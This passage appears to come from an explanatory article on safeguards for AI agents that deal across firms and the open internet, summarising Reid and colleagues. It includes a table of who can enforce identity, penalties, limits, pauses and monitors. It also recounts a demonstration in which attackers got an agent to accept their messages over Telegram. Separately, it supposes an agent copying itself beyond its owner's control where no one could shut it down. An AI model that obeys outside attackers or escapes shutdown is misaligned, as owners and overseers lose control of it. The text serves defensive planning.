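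This division of work gives people fewer decisions, but each one matters more. If a manager sets the wrong refund limit, the mistake affects every case the limit covers, rather than the single refund a reviewer might wrongly approve. The manager also has more time, can ask colleagues and can test the limit on past data before applying it. These are good reasons to expect better judgement, but the experiments on reviewers measured only how well people catch bad actions, so they don't show how well people write rules.

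### Who has the power to act

| Safeguard | Inside one firm | Between firms | On the open internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The firm | The marketplace, or the firms by agreement | Only owners who choose to join a scheme |
| Penalties | The firm can withdraw permissions or replace the agent | The marketplace can fine or suspend sellers | Courts, if someone can find the owner |
| Limits on speed and numbers | The firm | The marketplace | Each website for its own visitors, nobody for the total |
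| Automatic pauses | The firm | The marketplace, on its own platform | Nobody across platforms |
| Group tests | The firm | Firms together | Each firm, against imagined strangers |
| Monitors | The firm can read every log | The marketplace can see what happens on it | Nobody can see the whole |

A firm can use every safeguard in the table internally, and the main obstacles are cost and attention. If it relies on human approval alone, it gives up protection it could have.

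When agents act for different firms, safeguards depend largely on the marketplace operator, which may earn more when prices are high. Agents can also deal with each other over channels that the marketplace doesn't run, where its limits and monitors don't apply. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs got an OpenClaw agent to accept messages from an attacker over the messaging service Telegram. Firms can reduce this risk by allowing their agents to connect only to approved services.

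On the open internet, the technical standards for identity mostly exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free certificates that browsers can check. Withdrawing an agent's credential is harder, because no central authority can notify everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly would help, but they work badly for agents that run for months.

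Nobody can order a pause across all platforms either, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would be protected from legal claims over the interruption. If an agent copied itself onto computers that its owner did not control, no authority could shut down every copy. Reid and colleagues think these gaps need joint action, probably by standards bodies with public funding. Until then, a firm can decide which strangers its agents may deal with, limit how much its agents can lose, and treat anything a stranger's agent sends as potentially hostile.
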